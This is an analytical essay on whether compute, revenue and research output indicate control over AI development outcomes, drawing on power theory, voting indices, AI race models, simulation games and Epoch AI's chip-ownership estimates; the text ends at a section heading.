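# Measuring who controls AI development outcomes: compute, revenue and research output as indicators of influence

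## What the three measures count and what control means

Measuring influence over artificial intelligence means estimating how far a company or government can determine which AI systems get built, and on what terms. Analysts and officials usually start with quantities they can count. Three common ones are compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), revenue, and research output such as papers and patents. An organisation with a large share of these is big, but it may not have a large say over the systems that could do serious harm, and people often confuse the two.

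A case from outside AI shows that a measure of size can rise without any gain in influence. In 2014 Nigeria revised its gross domestic product statistics, and the figure rose by 89 percent overnight. The revision did not change what Nigeria could get other states to do. Yet Kitchen (2026) points out in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that many standard formulas for national power would have rated the country almost twice as powerful as the day before.

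### What each measure counts

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers. A developer sets them by running the program over large amounts of data and adjusting them again and again, a process called training. Training takes specialised chips. So does running the finished model, since every answer to a user costs processing time, and researchers need chips for their experiments too. Compute is the capacity for all of this work. Chips differ in speed, so counts often convert them into H100-equivalents: one unit equals the peak processing speed of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and a chip with twice that peak speed counts as two. (Peak speed is a ceiling. Real work runs slower, by an amount that depends on the software and on how well the chips are connected.)

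Compute looks like power for two reasons. An organisation needs a great deal of it to become a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Chips are also physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, so a government can hope to count them and perhaps withhold them.

Revenue run rate extrapolates recent revenue, usually one month's, to a full year. A company that took in $500 million last month has a run rate of $6 billion, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. For a fast-growing business, run rate is more up to date than annual accounts, but it is less reliable because later months may not match the one used, and it leaves out costs. People treat it as a sign of power because revenue pays for chips, researchers and lobbyists, and because it gives some idea of how many customers have built their work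 around the product.

Research output covers papers, citations, patents, notable models and the technical ideas that people credit to an organisation or a country. It can indicate influence because a laboratory whose methods other developers adopt has shaped systems it did not build and does not own. Of the three measures, it has the loosest connection to what an actor can do in the near term. Kitchen raises the same problem with research and development in assessments of states, where nearly everyone agrees that it underpins power but linking it to particular capabilities is hard.

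Spending figures often stand in for all three measures, but they record only inputs. Cost overruns and corrupt procurement raise a military budget without adding to what the army can do, and an overpriced data centre inflates a developer's budget in the same way.

### The decisions that make up control

Control over outcomes is the ability to change whether, when and with what safeguards somebody builds or deploys a risky AI system. That is still too coarse to look for in the world. It breaks down into at least these decisions:

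- Whether to train the system at all, and when. An actor who can only affect the date has something, but much less than an actor who can prevent the training run.
- Which safeguards to build in: what the model refuses to do, who monitors it, how well the developer protects the parameters from theft, and which tests the model has to pass before anyone outside uses it.
- Who gets access. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, sell it to selected customers, open it to the public, or publish the parameters so that others can run and alter the model themselves (an open-weight model).
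- Which uses to allow, through contracts, filters or law.
- Whether anyone can stop the system or withdraw it once it is running.

For a model that runs only on its developer's machines, the developer holds most of these on the first day, though other actors may hold one or two. The owner of a rented data centre might be able to cut off the chips. A large customer can bargain over permitted uses, and a legislature can forbid some of them outright. Even a large developer cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model after publishing it, so it loses most of its control over the model's uses and withdrawal.

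Control is hard to express as a single number because an actor can have a veto over one decision and no say in the others. An actor's share of the world's compute does not show which decision that share affects.

### Power as the difference an actor makes

Political scientists met the same problem in the 1950s, when they tried to establish who ran American cities and the United States Senate. Much of the later work starts from Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. Dahl gives the example of a man who stands on a street corner and commands all passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody thinks he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman at an intersection does have power over drivers if he sends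 them left when they would have gone straight on.

The definition turns on a comparison with what would have happened anyway, and Dahl gave the comparison a simple form. Let p₁ be the probability that the second actor takes some step if the first one acts, and p₂ the probability that it takes the same step if the first one does nothing. Then the amount of power, for that step and that way of acting, is

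M = p₁ − p₂

A student called Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M, the change in probability, is 0.98. If Dahl asks politely and the chance doesn't change, M is zero. M is negative when a request makes the action less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

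An example with invented numbers puts an AI developer in Jones's place. A government asks the developer to postpone a release by three months. The developer agrees with probability 0.7, but it had its own reasons for waiting and would have postponed with probability 0.6 anyway, so the government's M is 0.1. A small supplier of an irreplaceable part could make the same delay certain by holding back a shipment. That would raise the probability from 0.6 to 1, so the supplier's M is 0.4. The supplier therefore has four times the government's power over this one decision, which a comparison of their budgets would not show.

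In Dahl's scheme, resources form the *base* of an actor's power. He describes the base as inert and passive until the actor exploits it by some *means*, such as a promise or a threat. The *scope* is the set of responses that the actor can bring about. Dahl argues that, strictly speaking, two actors' power can be compared only by the responses they can evoke. Comparing their bases is useful as far as it helps to guess those responses.

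He also insists that the order of events matters. In his example, the president of a corporation announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but an investigation finds that every policy came from the head of the sales department. The same caution applies to AI companies, where the person who announces a decision may have had little influence on it.

M is hard to measure in practice, even under nearly ideal conditions. Dahl and two colleagues tried to measure it for 34 US senators who served from 1946 to 1954, all in one chamber, with a clear result each time and a published record of every vote. The definition also requires knowing what the Senate would have done had a given senator stayed out of it, and they didn't have that information. They had to treat each senator's recorded vote as a sign of which side he had worked for beforehand. This method can overrate what Dahl calls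 the chameleon, a senator who takes no position, guesses which way the chamber will go and votes accordingly. If he guesses well enough, he appears very powerful. A developer that announces a safeguard shortly before everyone else was going to adopt it would appear influential for the same reason.

The rankings were still informative because they differed so much by subject. Senator Magnuson ranked at or near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on tax and economic policy. If influence varied that much within one legislature, there is little reason to expect one ranking of "power over AI" to hold for both training decisions and rules about use.

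*Power and Luck* discusses the political philosopher Brian Barry's definition of power as an ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires", compared with what they would otherwise have been. This definition distinguishes power from luck. If a company opposes a safety law that would have failed anyway, it gets what it wanted by luck.

### Keeping matters off the table, and shaping what people want

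Dahl's own study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), identified influential people mainly by checking whose proposals won and whose lost. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that an actor can also work to keep an issue from coming up, and that when this succeeds completely, there is no decision for the researcher to find.

Bachrach and Baratz's best example is the CAC, a citizens' commission in New Haven that never vetoed a proposal by the mayor and made hardly any of its own. Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. But the mayor was good at judging what the commission would accept, and Bachrach and Baratz reply that it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that he proposed nothing it would have opposed. The record would look the same either way. In AI, a tally of votes, or of disputes won and lost, would similarly miss the bill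 that no legislator drafts because the industry would fight it, and the safety test that no one inside a company proposes because it would delay a release.

Bachrach and Baratz looked for a grievance, even one that had never reached the political system. In *Power* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that an actor may also exercise power over another by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants", so that no grievance forms. He argued that this can happen without brainwashing, through control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing. In AI, a developer could have this sort of influence if regulators and younger researchers learned from its publications what level of risk counts as normal.

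Shaping what people want is the most interesting of these forms of power and the easiest to allege without evidence. Showing that someone shaped a group's wants requires knowing what the group would have wanted otherwise. In one of the cases that Lukes drew on, steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, notes that Lukes repeatedly assumed that cleaner air would have cost no jobs, and that this assumption is central to the issue. If cleaner air did threaten jobs, the workers may have been weighing one interest against another. It is similarly hard to tell whether a public tolerates fast AI development because companies have taught people to think it inevitable or because people like the products.

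Baldwin disputes, with some justification, the usual textbook account of these ideas as three rival "faces" of power, with Dahl's as the crude first attempt. The 1957 definition requires only that A get B to do something different, whether by winning a vote, burying an issue or changing B's mind. Lukes conceded the point in 2015, though he thought the definition too broad to have guided the New Haven research. On this reading, the dispute was about where to look for evidence, and a single concept of power is enough, namely the difference an actor makes, including by keeping issues from coming up for decision.

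Lukes's 1974 essay defined the exercise of power as affecting someone contrary to that person's interests. In the introduction to the 2005 edition, Lukes calls this a mistake, since one can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. The correction matters for AI safety because it means that a developer that leads its rivals to adopt better safeguards has exercised power over them, even if they are glad of it afterwards.

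### Resources, actors and outcomes

Jeffrey Hart's *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) provides the clearest way to sort the measures. It distinguishes control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes. Each requires different evidence: how much an actor has, whom it can direct, and whether it brought about what it wanted.

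Hart's notes contain several cases in which economic strength did not bring control. In 1953, attempted economic sanctions led Iceland to move its trade from Britain to the Soviet Union. Britain's far larger economy did not give it control over Iceland, because Iceland could find another partner. Rhodesia's trade fell rapidly under sanctions from 1966 to 1968, but the country still resisted changing its constitution. In AI, the same problem arises in the search for chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. A supplier's market share overstates its control over a customer who can buy elsewhere or is willing to do without.

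Hart's remarks on the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, illustrate the difference between controlling actors and controlling outcomes. No member could raise its price for crude oil alone without losing buyers to a cheaper exporter. Each member fully controlled its own wells, but the price depended on what the members did together. Hart prefers the outcomes approach partly because it is the only one of the three that takes interdependence and collective action into account. Similarly, a government may be able to direct the one frontier AI developer on its territory and still fail to prevent a dangerous system, if a developer elsewhere builds it a few months later.

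By this distinction, compute, revenue and research output all measure control over resources. A complete list of who owns which chips would not show whether anyone acted differently as a result. Revenue involves other actors, since customers choose to pay, but a purchase gives the seller no particular control over how the customer, a rival or a regulator handles risk. Research output comes closest to measuring influence on what others do. A citation or an adopted method shows that somebody else took up the work, but not what they would have done without it. In a field where several groups work on the same problem, they might well have found much the same thing a little later.

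### Can a count of resources predict anything?

David Baldwin makes the best-known argument against using resources as a guide to outcomes in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). Observers keep being surprised when a strong state fails to get its way with a weak one, and they usually conclude that the strong state lacked the skill or the will to use its resources. Baldwin offers another explanation, that it "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". A resource that is valuable for one purpose may be worthless for another, and occasionally it does harm. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they don't help to elect an American as UN secretary-general, and Baldwin thinks they make it harder.

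Baldwin's remedy is to state who is trying to get whom to do what before counting anything. We can't judge whether an architect has enough materials until we know whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. Training a frontier model requires compute, so a large holding bears on whether and when its holder could train one. It bears much less on whether the holder could stop somebody else from doing so. It might even be a liability there, since a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres would lose a great deal from a pause and may find it hard to keep calling for restraint. Baldwin lists money, along with time, information and a reputation for credible threats, among the resources that are useful in the most situations, which is some reason to take revenue seriously as a sign of political influence. He adds that no political resource can be converted from one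 use to another as easily as money can in a market.

Counting resources is still useful because a government that wants to prevent a dangerous deployment has to know beforehand whom to deal with, and outcomes come too late for that. Kitchen argues more generally that it is more useful to know who is powerful than who was. He calls judging power only by results the exercise fallacy. The United States failed in Vietnam, but few people would conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam. Kitchen also describes the vehicle fallacy, which is mistaking the resources that produce power for power itself. A bottle of whiskey can make someone drunk, but whether it does depends on who drinks it, how much and where. Dahl, despite his strictness, expected studies of resources to remain indispensable.

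Baldwin and Kitchen disagree about Vietnam in a way that affects how one should read the AI evidence. Kitchen wants to keep a sense in which the United States was the more powerful side throughout. Baldwin holds that a country can be strong in one situation and weak in another, and that nothing further needs explaining. Baldwin's view seems more useful for a specific decision, such as whether a particular system gets a safeguard, because an actor that is powerful in general but cannot affect that decision does not control it. Kitchen's caution still applies to single cases, because Dahl's M is a difference between probabilities, and one delayed release or defeated law is only one outcome.

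Resources, unlike outcomes, can be counted in advance, but interpreting the count requires a theory of how the resource would change the decision in question. Kitchen notes that the right measure also varies between fields: sometimes it is rank, sometimes the gap between competitors, and sometimes the distance from the frontier. Twenty percent of the world's compute might be ample for training a dangerous model but useless for preventing one if the owners of the other eighty percent carry on.

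## When a larger share gives control: models and simulation games

Whether a share of compute brings control depends on the rule that turns many actors' choices into one outcome. Some of these rules are simple enough to work out on paper. Doing so shows how much an actor's control changes when the rule changes and the shares stay the same. It can't show who controls AI, because whoever builds the model picks the rule.

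### A vote weighted by compute

Based on outside estimates, five developers, A to E, hold 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent of their joint compute (the shares add up to 99.9 because of rounding). Suppose they vote on a question such as a joint pause, with votes in proportion to compute and more than half the votes needed to win. No such vote exists, but it is the easiest setting in which to calculate power from shares.

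The usual tool is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to win but would lose if that member left. A member's power is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Sixteen coalitions of the five developers win. A and B, with 54.2 percent between them, are the only winning pair. Any three developers win except C, D and E, which hold 45.7 percent, and any four win. A is critical in eight coalitions: the pair with B, the three trios that contain both A and B, the three trios that join A to two of the smaller developers, and the group of A, C, D and E. B is critical in the eight coalitions formed by swapping A and B in that list. C, D and E are each critical in four coalitions, the trios made up of that developer,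 either A or B, and one other small developer. The five developers are critical 28 times in total, split 8, 8, 4, 4 and 4.

So E, with 10.0 percent of the compute, has exactly as much power as C, with 19.4 percent. A's lead of 2.6 points over B is worth nothing. A different threshold gives different answers from the same shares:

| Developer | Share of compute (%) | Power under simple majority (%) | Power under two-thirds majority (%) | Power under unanimity (%) |
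| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 28.4 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 20 |
| B | 25.8 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 20 |
| C | 19.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 20 |
| D | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 20 |
| E | 10.0 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 20 |

Small errors in the shares can also matter a lot. If 4.4 points moved from A and B to the other three, any three developers could win a simple majority but no two could, so all five would have equal power. Outside estimates of the shares would have to be accurate to within about four points for the ranking to hold.

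Unanimity reduces every developer's ability to bring about a pause. The percentages do not show this, but Dahl's measure M (the change an actor makes to the probability of an outcome) does. Suppose each of the other four developers is as likely to support a pause as not. Under simple majority, A's support then changes the result in 8 of 16 possible line-ups, so its M is 0.5, and E's is 0.25. Under unanimity, all five have an equal M of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is lower than E's under simple majority. But each has gained the ability to prevent a pause for certain.

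### The sum of efforts, the best effort and the weakest

Developers mostly act separately, and everybody lives with the combined result. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good (something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it) simply add up. Hirshleifer added two other cases. In one case, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. In the other, only the largest contribution counts, typically when there is a single, overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might secure.

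Suppose the five developers put 9, 7, 6, 5 and 2 units of effort into safety. The world gets 29 units if efforts add up, 9 if only the best effort counts, and 2 if only the weakest does. If the developer at 9 doubles its effort, the sum rises to 38 and the best effort to 18, but the weakest is still 2. If the developer at 2 doubles its effort instead, the sum rises only to 31 and the best effort stays at 9, but the weakest rises to 4.

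Different AI risks plausibly fall under each of the three rules. Everyday misuse such as fraud is close to a sum, since each developer's filters remove some of it, and a developer with many users removes more. Finding a reliable way to detect a deceptive model is closer to a best-effort problem, because only one laboratory has to succeed, and the others can use the method if it publishes it. A large research budget improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. Theft is a weakest-link problem when several developers hold models with the same dangerous ability, because a thief needs only one copy and will target the least protected. For that risk, the biggest developer's share of compute is almost irrelevant, and that developer would do more good by helping the worst-defended laboratory than by further improving its own security.

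People provide too little of most public goods because they free-ride on others. Hirshleifer concluded that this shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-effort rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can make up for another person's low contribution, so each person has more reason to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

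It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI, because the incentive only works on people who want the good and know that it depends on them. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary lacks this incentive, and so does one that doesn't realise its security is the worst in the field.

### When one developer is enough

Release decisions are a harsher version of the same problem, because one release can undo everybody else's restraint. If each of N actors independently has probability p of releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one of them does is

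P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For five developers with a 10 percent chance each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived the formula from a model of honest mistakes. Each agent estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, each agent has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging it. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The agents are not selfish and their individual estimates are unbiased, but the initiative goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive.

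The formula has no term for a developer's size. If developer A stopped releasing systems and the other four stayed at 10 percent, the danger would fall from 41 to 34 percent. A's M is therefore about 0.07, and E's is the same. Compute matters as an entry requirement, because a developer too small to build the harmful system has a p of zero. Above that level, more compute doesn't give a developer more influence over what the others release.

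The 41 percent figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But developers read the same papers and may rely on the same outside testers, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. If they coincided completely, the chance of a release would be 10 percent. For actors like these, the chance is probably between 10 and 41 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case in which the staff of a magazine, with no weapons programme, overruled four nuclear powers on whether to keep a secret. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it.

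One release is enough to spread a dangerous model, and the same arithmetic applies when a single actor can block something good. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and if each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, 41 percent of resolutions would fail. A voluntary pause among developers is similar, because one refusal may be enough to break it.

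As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should hold back more as their number grows. In one of their examples, the estimated benefit that justifies acting rises from about half a standard deviation with two agents to one standard deviation with four. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support such conformity, and notes that the original paper concedes this. The objection is a real problem for the remedy but does not affect the claim about power, since the magazine could override four governments whether or not it was right to.

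### How a rival's position sets the leader's safety

So far each actor's carelessness has been treated as fixed, but in a race it depends on the competition. The standard starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

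The last parameter is enmity, e. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team therefore doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in n for n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

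s = μ / (e × n)

(or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1). With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Adding competitors raises the risk even though every team wants to avoid the disaster.

When all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader with capability 0.9 and a rival at 0.4 can choose a safety level of 0.5, since the rival could match its score only by dropping all precautions. If the rival is at 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. The runner-up builds nothing, but the gap between it and the leader determines how dangerous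 the winner's system is. This fits Kitchen's point that the gap is sometimes what counts. A table of market shares with the leader at the top would not show this danger.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger tends to rise when teams have more information about capabilities. With the same parameters, making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent for two teams, and from 80 to 83 percent for five.

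A more recent model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to racing flat out. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed, slower speed. Danger begins when the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and it stays the same or grows as that firm moves further beyond it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

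In the restrained equilibrium of this game, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance past the threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival has caught up. The size of its lead therefore limits how long it can pause the frontier alone. If the follower needs six months to catch up, the leader can pause the frontier for at most six months before it needs the follower to stop too.

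Whether the follower does stop depends mostly on how likely disaster is. For a constant yearly hazard λ, two firms level with the threshold both do better by moving along it together than by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If racing raises profits by 10 percent a year and safety moves at half speed, a 5 percent yearly chance of disaster is enough to make restraint the better choice. The firms may still race, though. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm may race only because it expects the other to.

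They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model each team chooses only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only frighten it, whereas firms in the 2026 model keep watching each other and can respond when one breaks its restraint. The 2026 model's assumption seems more realistic for developers that release new models every few months.

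There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

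That fits the idea that a comfortable lead allows caution. The effect of a lead was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full regression, though (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The risk was also private, so the experiment did not model a disaster that hits everyone.

### What one restrained laboratory changes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much one developer's restraint achieves. Three equal labs each decide what fraction of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. One lab wins a commercial prize, and those that arrive early have better odds of winning it. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

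Each lab keeps the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. In Gan's main scenario, a racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. If a rule delayed all three labs together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. So the labs race, putting 50 percent of their compute into research, finishing in 18 months, and running a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

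If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a rule bound all three labs to the same low level, the risk would fall to 6 percent. By acting alone, the lab achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

Even that figure overstates the lab's influence. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have dropped to about 61 percent, because one of three sources of danger had nearly gone. Only about four of the eighteen points come from changes in other labs' behavior. A lab with a third of the frontier can remove roughly its own third of the hazard but has little control over the rest.

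The numbers are scenario inputs. Gan takes the 75 percent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and replacing it with 25 percent shrinks the gap between racing and a common rule from 69 points to 21. Rivals may also respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up, which happens in the model when the prize is small compared with what each lab stands to lose. Since the labs are all the same size, the model can't be used to test whether a developer with 28 percent of the compute would influence its rivals more than one with 10 percent.

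### How long a compute lead lasts

All these models take the set of competitors as given, but that set changes as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that any given capability costs less to reach, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that actors already spending heavily get more capability for the same money. Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and smaller ones reach them later.

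Some made-up numbers show how much later a developer with less compute might reach the same capability. If two developers each spend a constant amount of compute on training, and efficiency doubles every year for both, a developer with 1/R of the other's compute needs log₂ R doublings to reach the other's current level. Developer A has 2.84 times E's compute, which is about one and a half doublings, so E is 18 months behind. An actor with a hundredth of A's compute is between six and seven years behind. If efficiency doubled every six months, both delays would be half as long. The compute ratios would not change, but A would have half as much time in which it alone decided how to use a new capability.

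Pilz, Heim and Brown also consider access through online services, published parameters and industrial espionage, which shorten the delay further because the recipient does not have to repeat the training. A large developer's lead therefore gives it real but temporary control, though it can extend the lead by continuing to increase its spending. On this argument, large investors also have a particular responsibility, because they will usually be the first to find a dangerous capability and can prepare defences before others catch up.

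*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, with diffusion closing a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month on top of the follower's own research. In a simplified version, the leader's research outpaces the follower's by one capability point a month, and diffusion closes 5 percent of the gap each month. The gap stops growing at 20 points, because the follower then gains one point a month from diffusion, so a permanent advantage in resources produces only a limited lead. The paper also assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, so a leader that waits may leave the frontier to a less careful developer.

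Gan draws a more hopeful conclusion from the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the labs would stop racing and slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that actual publication is delayed, leaves some research private and reaches foreign rivals. It also increases the number of actors who might release something harmful, the problem Bostrom and colleagues describe. Sharing research can therefore weaken the motive to race while making restraint harder, and these models don't establish which effect is larger.

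### Simulation games

Some researchers have turned to role-play to study bluffing, alliances and elections, which equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, held from September 2020 to July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play states and two play technology companies, for example the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though conference sessions had up to 60. The groups came from a range of places, including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

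Each team has scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, a budget, and an AI research capacity that combines researchers, data and compute. Each turn covers two years. During a turn, a team may take two policy actions of its own invention, and it divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others'. A facilitator then determines the results using the scores, dice and a good deal of judgement.

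Across the sessions, teams hoarded researchers and compute, and companies lectured governments about safety but neglected it themselves as the finish approached. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to prevent a deployment. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop jointly, someone usually cheated. In roughly a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute, since most advanced chips come from there. Such disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

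In the simulation games, too, having more resources did not always give a bloc control. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could erase the research lead in a single turn.

No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the dangers well. This is probably some evidence of how hard it is to stop at the last step. But teams deployed at the end of the session, when they had nothing left to gain from waiting, and the players risked losing only a game. Some groups paused development earlier, and those games tended to end better.

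The game's results can't establish who has influence in the world, mainly because the designers built the influence into the game. They decided which actors got a team and what a point of cyber power could do. In early free-form versions, they tried adding actors that had neither advanced AI research nor authority over it, and found that these actors rarely changed the outcome. That may be true in the world too, but a game that runs on research points would produce this result even if it weren't.

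The facilitators later acknowledged that their choice of teams was questionable. They had picked very large companies, but small startups led in the most innovative AI. They included Microsoft mainly because of its billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, assuming the partnership would last. Anyone who judged influence by company size in 2020 would have made the same mistake.

Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The study consists of the recollections of three people who also designed the game, ran the sessions and helped write the paper. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, many already worried about AI, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave.

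A better test of influence would be to run the same game many times, change one team's score, and see how often the ending changed. That would give a value of M for each kind of power, but the value would apply only inside the game, where the facilitator's beliefs about the world determine what each point of power can do.

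## Counting compute: who owns it and who uses it

The five developers in the voting example are OpenAI (A), Google DeepMind (B), Anthropic (C), Meta Superintelligence Labs (D) and SpaceXAI (E), which was formerly called xAI and now belongs to SpaceX. Their shares come from estimates of the compute each laboratory used in December 2025, made by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI development. A ranking by ownership would look quite different because OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, while Amazon and Microsoft, which are not among the five, own many.

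### Working back from sales to owners

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI starts from sales. It divides the revenue published by vendors such as Nvidia by an estimated average price to get a rough number of chips. Working out who bought them is harder. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Financial analysts estimate those amounts. Analysts at Bloomberg, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Only about 88 percent of that revenue came from data centres, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was 19 / 0.88, or between 21 and 22 percent.

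Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending and sometimes changes the analysts' estimates. The analysts attributed about 11 percent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment that year, which is hard to believe of a company rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI therefore raised the figure to about 13 percent. It treats Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they design themselves, and for xAI it counts the capacity of the company's data centres.

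Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. It then draws many random combinations of values from these ranges and publishes the median result with a 90 percent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. The researchers acknowledge that some of the ranges are guesses.

By this method, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own data centres on the largest scale) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Its newsletter gave different numbers for what seems to be the same trend, a rise from about 60 percent at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. Both rises are seven or eight points, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the share grew. But a difference of a point or two between years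 would mean little when two of Epoch AI's figures are four points apart.

Google is the largest owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, the chips Google designs for its own data centres. The conversion leaves out differences in memory and software, so a million H100-equivalents of TPUs may do more or less useful work than a million H100s, depending on the job.

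According to its FAQ, the ownership count is meant to describe which companies "control" AI compute. This is narrower than control over outcomes. When a laboratory uses a cloud company's chips, the count assigns them to the cloud company. Google's total therefore includes chips on which Anthropic, one of its main competitors, trains its models.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100s

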